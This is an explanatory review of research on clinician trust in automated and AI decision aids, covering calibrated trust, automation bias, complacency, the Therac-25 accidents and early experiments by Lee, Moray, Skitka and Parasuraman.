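# Trust in clinical technology, from automation to AI

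## What it means to trust a clinical machine

Research on trust in clinical technology studies how clinicians come to depend on machines that advise them, and when they should. These machines include bedside alarms, programs that check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, software that marks suspicious regions on medical images and, most recently, language models that discuss a diagnosis. All of them make mistakes, so clinicians who follow every output will sometimes follow a wrong one, but ignoring every output would mean losing any help the machines could give. Researchers first studied this problem among pilots and plant operators, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

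An experiment on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) illustrates most of those terms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists graded 45.5 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and inexperienced ones 19.8 percent.

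The radiologists saw a suggestion beside every image, so we can't tell from these figures how well they would have graded the twelve images alone, and some of the twelve may have been hard. But difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when the wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers followed it more than very experienced readers did, with a mean bias score of 4.0 against 1.2.

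### Attitude, property and act

Researchers distinguish three things that everyday speech calls "trust": how a person feels about a machine, how far the machine deserves to be trusted, and how the person uses it.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the mammography case, the goal is a correct grade, nobody in the reading room knows the right answer, and both the patient and the radiologist are vulnerable.

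Trustworthiness means the properties of a machine and its makers that would justify trust. Actual trustworthiness is measured on the system itself, while perceived trustworthiness is a user's judgment of it. The software in the experiment was right on 28 of the 40 test images, so its actual trustworthiness on that set was 70 percent by the simplest measure, accuracy.

Reliance is the observable act of using the machine's output, whatever the user thinks of it. If a radiologist would have chosen the same category without the software, her agreement with it is not evidence that she relied on it.

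Any of these can occur without the others. A radiologist who sees software make ten correct suggestions in a row has good grounds to trust it, even if it then errs on nearly a third of the cases. Another radiologist may distrust an excellent new product because an older one was disappointing. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that trustworthiness influences trust but does not fully determine it.

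Trust and reliance can also diverge. A radiologist who doubts the software may still accept the category it assigns because she has sixty images left to read and an hour left in her shift. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so a very experienced radiologist may think well of the software but not use it because she trusts her own judgment more.

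### Willingness to be vulnerable

The most influential model of trust describes trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A manager who checks every line of a subordinate's report takes no risk on the subordinate. Similarly, a radiologist who grades the whole image before looking at the software's suggestion takes very little risk on the software.

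Mayer and colleagues named three grounds on which one party judges another trustworthy:

- Ability is the set of skills that makes the other party competent in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

The grounds for trust vary independently. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can still wreck a protégé's career. Ability is also specific to a task, so Mayer and colleagues consider the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete without "to do what?"

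*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the three grounds to medical software: whether the system can accomplish the task (ability), whether it advances the interests of the user or patient (benevolence), and whether it adheres to rules, ethics and agreements (integrity). Ability applies easily to a program, but benevolence and integrity fit the manufacturer better because a program has no motives. The manufacturer chooses how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed cancers, and whether to publish its error rates.

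The 1995 model also describes a sequence. A person starts with a general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Perceptions of that party's ability, benevolence and integrity then raise or lower trust. The person weighs this trust against the perceived risk of the situation and acts on it only if the trust is greater. The outcome feeds back into the perceptions. In the mammography experiment, the ten correct suggestions were good outcomes that raised the software's perceived ability before the first wrong one appeared. Because people weigh trust against risk, the same level of trust can lead to different actions. A radiologist might accept a suggestion that keeps a patient on routine screening but hesitate over one from the same software that would send her for a biopsy.

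Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. They give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody tells him anything. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that her software consistently misses one kind of tumour can work around the gap, but she has no reason to trust the software to detect that tumour.

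Research on machines has kept much of this model, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that writers on automation usually call trust an attitude, while writers on human relations call it a willingness. Lee and See justified the change by arguing that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. If "trust" means the intention or the behaviour, its effects can't be separated from those of workload and self-confidence. Applying the model to machines is also difficult because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Whether software counts as such a party is still in dispute.

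### Calibrated trust

More trust is not always better, as a graph by Lee and See shows. It plots the user's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. Wong and colleagues redrew it for medical AI, plotting perceived trustworthiness against actual trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches the machine's actual trustworthiness for the task. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust.

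If accuracy alone is the measure of trustworthiness, the software that was right on 70 percent of the test images scores 0.7. A radiologist who judged it by the first ten images would put its accuracy near 1.0, well above the diagonal. One who gave it 0.4 after a bad experience elsewhere would be below the diagonal. Whether a given level of trust is too high or too low depends on the software's actual accuracy. A perceived accuracy of 0.7 would be over-trust in software that is right half the time, but under-trust in software that is right nine times in ten. A hospital that sets out to "increase trust" in a product may therefore not be helping its clinicians, since they may already trust it too much.

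The graph is difficult to fill in with data. Wong and colleagues count both governance and competence towards actual trustworthiness, and governance has no obvious unit. They also describe the vertical axis as users' "belief and reliance", which puts an attitude and an act on one scale, although the definitions separate them.

Calibration is limited because it concerns a general level of trust, while clinicians must judge each case. A radiologist who correctly believes that the software is right on 70 percent of images still does not know which images it gets wrong. To protect the patient, the radiologist needs appropriate reliance, which means following the software's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

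| | The suggested category is right | The suggested category is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The radiologist rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a radiologist learns that she has been too trusting and resolves to follow only half of the suggestions, without any way of telling good from bad. On average she now follows six of the twelve wrong ones, which is an improvement, but she also rejects 14 of the 28 right ones. Visser and colleagues argue that lower trust reduces reliance in general, whereas correcting overreliance requires the ability to identify reasons not to rely in a particular case. They therefore think that distrust, in the sense of vigilance and scepticism, deserves study as a separate dimension that can exist alongside trust, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this separation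 is still thin.

Older papers use other words for the same cells of the table. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose paper set much of the terminology for automation, called overreliance "misuse" and the rejection or neglect of a capable machine "disuse". Visser and colleagues use "overtrust" for the act of relying when one should not, called overreliance here.

### Automation bias and complacency

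Automation bias is one habit of mind that can lead to overreliance. It is the tendency to use automated advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A radiologist with this bias sees the suggested category, looks for evidence that supports it, and then stops looking.

The errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a radiologist rates a harmless finding as more suspicious because the software did. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. Many image-reading programs mark only suspicious regions, and a reader who passes over a tumour because the software did not mark it has made an omission error. Either form can lead to a missed diagnosis. If the software classifies a cancer as benign and the radiologist agrees, the error is one of commission because the radiologist followed explicit advice.

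*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment on prescribing software, found both forms. When the software failed to display an alert it should have, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than they did with no decision support. They also acted on false alerts. The comparison with unaided work ties the additional errors directly to the software's presence, which the mammography figures cannot do.

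Complacency is insufficient monitoring of automation that is assumed to be working. It differs in emphasis from automation bias, in which a clinician may look at the evidence but give the machine's advice too much weight. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review written for clinicians, reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model based on attention. They found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention.

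### Overreliance without over-trust

Too much trust is one plausible cause of overreliance, but there are others. Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes Dratsch and colleagues as worried that radiologists who come to trust such software may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them".

Haste and workload are the most obvious reasons a clinician might follow a suggestion without trusting it much. Checking takes time, so a busy clinician may accept advice that she would rate as mediocre. Parasuraman and Riley listed mental workload and risk alongside trust among the influences on whether people use automation. Low self-confidence works in a similar way, since a trainee may have a modest opinion of the software but trust his own judgment even less. The inexperienced radiologists' poor scores could reflect over-trust, self-doubt or an inability to see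 that the suggestion was wrong, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

Fear of blame is another possible cause. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with parties they do not trust when control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives compel them to. Liability could similarly lead a clinician to follow a machine they do not trust. A radiologist who thinks a warning is false may still order the biopsy, because a cancer missed after overriding the warning would be harder to defend than an unnecessary test. But accountability can also have the opposite effect. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. The effect probably depends largely on whether clinicians expect to be blamed for poor judgement or for disagreeing with the machine.

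Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests a single fault in the user when several mechanisms may be involved. Organisations then respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. For example, a lecture on the software's error rate may help a radiologist who believes the software is nearly perfect, but it will do little for one who already doubts it and has ninety seconds per image.

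### From reliability to the single case

In the 1990s, as Wong and colleagues recount, research concentrated on whether automated systems were reliable and predictable. That question suited the clinical software of the period. A program that checked prescriptions against a fixed list of dangerous drug pairs missed anything outside the list, but a pharmacist could in principle find out what the list contained. Nobody can write such a list for a model that has learned its behaviour from data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable model could give a confident but wrong estimate of low cancer risk for a case unlike those it learned from, and how a busy clinician could accept it without question. The model's good average record would make that error harder to catch.

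The emphasis has moved from whether a machine is reliable to when a person should rely on it. The first question still matters, because nobody can calibrate trust in a machine without knowing how reliable it is. The second goes back to at least 1987, when, according to Wong and colleagues, the first model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids appeared.

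## 1981 to 1999: operators, reliability and the first experiments on automation bias

Trust in machines became a research subject in control rooms and cockpits. By the early 1980s, computers ran chemical plants and airliners much of the time, and psychologists began to ask what work remained for the people in charge of them. In *Ironies of Automation*, which researchers still cite, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for the person doing it.

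### The tasks left to people

Bainbridge wrote that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they then need more skill than usual.

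Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill in endoscopists who work with AI.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator and then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A radiologist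 is in a similar position if a hospital buys software to find cancers that radiologists miss and then asks her to catch its mistakes.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. If people had to check a computer's individual decisions, she argued, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, since its operators would have the least practice.

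Her paper argued from existing research and reported no new experiment. Some of the evidence she cited suggests that operators are not always passive. In one study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Trust between people, applied to decision aids

Bainbridge mentioned trust only in passing, when she warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often just to keep them alert. Wong and colleagues identify Bonnie Muir's 1987 study as the first centred on trust in automation. Muir extended theories of trust between people to decision aids, which are programs that recommend a course of action.

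Muir's goal was calibrated trust. In her model, trust changes as the user gains experience with the machine, so a designer can influence it through what the user sees.

In a fuller version of the model, published in 1994, trust develops from predictability to dependability and then to faith. For example, a pharmacist with a new dosing program first notices that it gives consistent answers. She comes to depend on it once it has handled some difficult patients well. Eventually she has faith that it will cope with cases she has never seen it handle.

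Muir and Neville Moray tested these ideas in a simulated process plant and published the results in 1996. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But trust seemed to begin with faith, which they had expected to be the last stage.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate that result, published in 2021, and classes it as failed. Later experiments with the same kind of task supported neither the proposed order in which trust develops nor the reverse. The order is therefore unsettled, but the goal of calibrating trust does not depend on it.

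Borrowing from theories of trust between people has better support. *The dynamics of trust* describes simulated process-control experiments in which people shared tasks with either automation or a human partner. Trust was related to how tasks were allocated in the same way for both, but more weakly for human partners.

### Why operators switched to manual control

John Lee, a doctoral student of Moray's at the University of Illinois, studied how trust affects the use of automation from moment to moment. His *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and tracked the operators' ratings of their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. He and Moray published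 related papers in 1992 and 1994.

In the first experiment, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Trust fell when the automation failed and recovered slowly afterwards, so an operator could still distrust a controller that was working properly again. Even an operator who responds sensibly to experience may therefore have poorly calibrated trust for a while after a repair.

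In the second experiment, Lee compared trust and self-confidence with what the operators did, and found that they tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. For example, an operator who rates her trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and her own manual control at 8 has reason to switch the controller off. Another operator who trusts it equally but rates her own control at 4 has reason to leave it on.

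Lee described the pattern with a time-series model, which uses earlier values as well as current ones. The model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers, though part of this was due to the biases. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used different faults and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

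Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and Moray (1992) found in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When faults disrupted manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Better information about the automation might not have helped them, because they also needed to recognise that their own control was failing.

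The fourth experiment found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it means people are least likely to be looking when a machine they trust fails.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The people who operated the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had much less chance of noticing a failure. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records.

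The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam current about 100 times stronger, and a rotating turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of this protection.

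AECL had little basis for its confidence in that software. One programmer had written it over several years, reusing some routines from an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a one in 100 billion probability that the computer would select the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure.

The first known accident happened in Marietta, Georgia. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician she had been burned. The technician replied this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him it could not.

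Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, as was standard practice, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth pause it suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It modified the switch system and claimed that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL told it in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible. Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, that spring.

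Wong and colleagues are partly right to present the Therac-25 as a case of operators who relied too heavily on automation, but its manufacturer, AECL, was more overconfident in the machine than the operators were. One operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. But she also testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's constant malfunction messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. Operators thus ignored the machine's warnings but believed its dose readings, which they had no independent way to check.

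The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. Software with a good record in one machine can therefore be dangerous in another. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a coding error alone, because fixing each error as it appeared did not make the machine safe. AECL had no proper system for following up accident reports. Hospital users found the problems and forced the company to act.

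### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Misuse and disuse are two of four terms that Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. The terms separate a user's mistakes from those of the people who design and introduce the automation. The clinical examples below are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A person voluntarily turns automation on or off | A pharmacist turns on interaction checking for a patient who takes ten drugs |
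| Misuse | A person relies on automation too much | A doctor prescribes a dangerous combination because the program gave no warning |
| Disuse | A person neglects or underuses automation | A nurse silences a heart monitor after a night of false alarms and misses a real emergency |
| Abuse | Designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on people's performance | A hospital reduces pharmacists to approving a program's dose checks, without asking whether they will still notice its errors |

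Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse and traced many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 is an emergency, 100,000 readings will include 100 emergencies. The monitor will detect 95 of them and give 4,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 54 is real, even though both of the monitor's error rates are only 5 percent. A nurse who starts to ignore the monitor is right that most of its alarms are false, but she will also ignore the real ones.

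Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, as the Therac-25 illustrates. AECL removed independent safeguards, which left operators dependent on the software. The machine also stopped so often that operators learned to press the key and proceed. Telling them to be more careful would not have fixed either design problem.

### Measuring automation bias

None of this work had established whether automation makes people miss things they would otherwise notice, since a bored operator might miss a warning light with or without a computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people performed the same simulated flight task with and without an automated aid.

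*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. There were 100 events over eight sessions. The aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

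Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these omission rates as 41 percent and 3 percent. The gap is strong evidence that the aid reduced vigilance, because both groups had the same gauges and events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65 percent. This rate has no comparison group because the other students received no such instructions.

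The published summary reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but in Skitka's NASA report the aided group had the better overall score, 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The results differ because they count different events. On the 88 events for which the aid was right, aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students. On the other 12, aided students answered fewer than six correctly, while unaided students, who received no wrong instructions, got nearly all of them right. Whether the higher overall score justifies the additional errors on those 12 events depends on how serious the errors are, and in medicine a single missed event may outweigh many small gains.

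The aid alerted students to 94 percent of events, but they estimated on average that it caught only about 81 percent, so overestimating its reliability does not explain why they relied on it when they should not have. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and she and her colleagues compared the effect to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

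If people rely on a computer to keep watch as they would on a teammate, adding a second person might not help much either. Skitka tested this with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the result is little evidence about a partner whose only job is to watch, but the setup resembles a ward where the colleague who double-checks has other work. Neither instructions to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training), but not fewer omission errors.

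Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students, who had only ten minutes' practice. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so a questionnaire would have given a misleading picture of how they behaved.

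### Fixed rules and a trained operator

Most of these researchers had in mind a machine that follows fixed rules, as the prescription checkers of the time did. Wong and colleagues add that these checkers did not explicitly indicate uncertainty and often needed a person to judge unusual cases. When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer consultation systems in 1981, the ability to explain advice ranked highest among the physicians' demands. A program built from written rules could do this fairly directly by listing the rules it had applied.

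Researchers also assumed that a machine's performance was stable enough to learn. Skitka's aid made the same number of errors for every student, and an operator in Lee's plant could expect a controller to work as before once a fault had passed. If a machine's reliability stays the same, users can usually judge from experience how far to trust it. The Therac-25 was already an exception. Other hospitals had used it since 1983, apparently without incident, but their experience did not show what the software could do under different conditions.

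The people in these studies were trained operators with some independent means of checking the machine. Bainbridge's operators had often run the process by hand. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so following a wrong instruction was clearly an error. Clinicians seldom have a check that reliable. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of a mammogram can look at the image again, but her own reading may also be wrong.

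## 2000 to 2015: models of when trust is appropriate

By 2000, experiments had shown that people could rely on automation too much or too little. The findings came from cockpits, process plants and driving simulators, and some of them seemed to conflict. Lee and See wrote their 2004 review partly to reconcile them. They argued that trust guides people when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for them to understand the machine completely. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust.

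Some hospital software, for example, monitors vital signs and test results and alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who receives an alert at night can't review everything that went into it, so her decision depends partly on how much she trusts it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See named three bases for trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues had described in people.

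Performance is what the machine does and has done. A nurse who remembers that most of last month's alerts were real infections trusts the software for its performance. Process is how the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation. A doctor who knows that the software uses white blood cell counts may doubt an alert about a patient if chemotherapy has altered that patient's counts. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it as intended. If the designers built the software for adults in an emergency department, staff there have more reason to trust it than staff on a children's ward do.

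People also infer one basis for trust from another. After a run of correct alerts, a nurse may conclude that the software's method is sound without knowing anything about it. Lee and See warned that trust with only one basis can be fragile. If the nurse knows only the software's record, a bad week gives her reason to doubt all its alerts. The doctor who knows about the blood counts can see why the alerts failed for chemotherapy patients and keep trusting them for others.

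The three bases also help explain why trust seemed to begin with faith in Muir and Moray's experiment. Lee and See pointed out that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of its performance. They concluded that trust develops according to the information available rather than in fixed stages.

### How trust forms

Lee and See described three ways people turn this information into trust. In the analytic route, people reason from evidence, as when a doctor compares last month's alerts with the patients' final diagnoses. They thought this was a better account of how people should judge a machine than of how they usually do, because experts seldom make such calculations while they work.

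On the analogical route, people decide whether to trust a machine based on its reputation or a familiar category they place it in. A nurse may trust new software because she likes the same company's heart monitor. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

In the affective route, emotions shape trust. A false alarm that frightens a patient's family, for example, may make a nurse distrust the software more than its overall record justifies. Lee and See considered this route the strongest influence, and argued that feelings affect reasoning more than reasoning affects feelings. Some of their evidence came from patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason but made poor choices in a gambling task. The task did not involve trusting a machine, so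 the evidence for this part of the model is indirect.

If Lee and See are right, publishing an error rate will not be enough to correct clinicians' trust, because it mainly affects trust formed through analytic reasoning.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See used resolution and specificity to judge how well trust matches a machine. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine, or to its capability at a particular time.

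Suppose a doctor covers two wards that use the same sepsis software, and each ward gets 100 alerts a year. On the surgical ward, 90 are correct. On the haematology ward, where many patients have abnormal blood counts for reasons other than sepsis, only 50 are. The doctor expects 70 percent of alerts to be correct on either ward.

| Ward | Correct alerts | Actual accuracy | Accuracy the doctor expects |
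|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 90 of 100 | 90% | 70% |
| Haematology | 50 of 100 | 50% | 70% |
| Both | 140 of 200 | 70% | 70% |

Her trust is perfectly calibrated on average but wrong on both wards. The consequences depend on how sure she wants to be before she acts. If she starts treatment at once whenever she thinks an alert is at least 60 percent likely to be correct, she will treat all 200 patients, 60 of them on false alerts. If she requires 80 percent, she will examine every patient first, and the 90 surgical patients who do have sepsis will wait. Under either rule, a doctor with good resolution would treat the surgical patients at once and examine the haematology patients first. She would then treat only ten patients on false alerts, although the 50 haematology patients with sepsis would still wait for an examination.

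The doctor's trust also lacks specificity, because she has a single level of trust for the whole product. Even if she judged each ward separately and expected 72 percent accuracy on one and 68 percent on the other, her resolution would still be poor, because her trust would differ by only four points between the wards while the product's accuracy differs by 40.

People can develop specific trust when they can see which part of a system has failed. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A hospital could similarly help its doctors by reporting the software's accuracy separately for each ward, since they cannot tell from a hospital-wide average how accurate it is on a particular ward.

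Specificity over time is how closely trust follows changes in a machine's capability. Operators' trust recovered slowly after a fault. Lee and See described this lag mathematically, with the fault's effect on trust largest at first and then fading exponentially.

### Types and levels of automation

How much a user can learn about a machine depends partly on which tasks it performs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way to decide which tasks to automate and how far. They divided the work into four functions, and designers can automate each to a different degree.

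| Function | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The software displays the readings that nurses enter | The software collects readings and highlights the important ones |
| Analysing information | It plots each reading over time | It combines the readings into a risk score |
| Selecting a decision | It lists possible treatments | It chooses one treatment |
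| Implementing the action | It drafts an order for a doctor to complete | It starts the infusion |

They used a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5, it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

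Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how each choice would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were fairly willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information, but more cautious about high levels of decision automation where mistakes are dangerous, because a person may have to take over.

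The 2000 paper on levels of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues is a design proposal and reports no experiment that measured trust at different levels. Wong and colleagues credit it with reporting an inverted-U relationship between trust and the level of automation, with trust highest at moderate levels, but the paper contains no such result. Even if such a curve existed, trust would not necessarily be best calibrated at the level where it was highest.

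There are other arguments for moderate automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is happening and can step in. According to slides on a NASA training site, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Wong and colleagues may therefore be right to favour software that recommends a treatment and waits for approval. However, these arguments concern awareness and recovery from failure, and the 2000 paper gives Wong and colleagues no evidence about trust.

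The scale also has critics. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A ward with several kinds of staff and software is probably harder to place on a ten-level scale than one operator with one controller.

The distinction between functions is still useful for understanding trust. Lee and See noted that people can watch a machine gather information even when they do not rely on it. A doctor who ignores a risk score can still see whether it was right. But she can't see how well an automatic infusion pump works while she controls the infusion by hand. If she distrusts the pump at the start, she won't use it and will have little chance to find out that she was wrong. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to use a machine regularly and another to avoid it.

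### Complacency and bias as products of attention

These models treat trust largely as a matter of what users know and feel. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave more weight to attention. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both, users give too little attention to evidence that would reveal the machine's error.

In their account, a person has limited attention and several tasks that compete for it. A machine that usually works seems to need less attention, so the person moves some of it to other tasks. If the machine then fails to warn of a problem, he may miss it, which is an omission error. If the machine gives wrong advice, he may follow it without checking the evidence, or after looking at the evidence without taking it in, which is a commission error. As long as the machine works, neglect has no visible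 consequences. Each uneventful shift strengthens the habit, and a failure that the person notices weakens it.

Experiments on monitoring fit this account. People detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but they missed many more when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. To test whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained this result, Parasuraman and his colleagues repeated the work with highly experienced pilots, and then with rare faults. They found the same pattern both times.

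The account predicts this result for pilots and should apply to senior doctors too. Experts know where to look and what an error looks like, but their attention is still limited. They may also have worked for years with a machine that seldom fails, which gives them more reason to look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, and that neither simple practice nor instructions prevent them. Expertise still helps, as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment showed.

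Changing the task may work better than telling people to be careful. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants detected substantially more automation failures after taking back manual control of engine monitoring for ten minutes. This result supports Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual practice.

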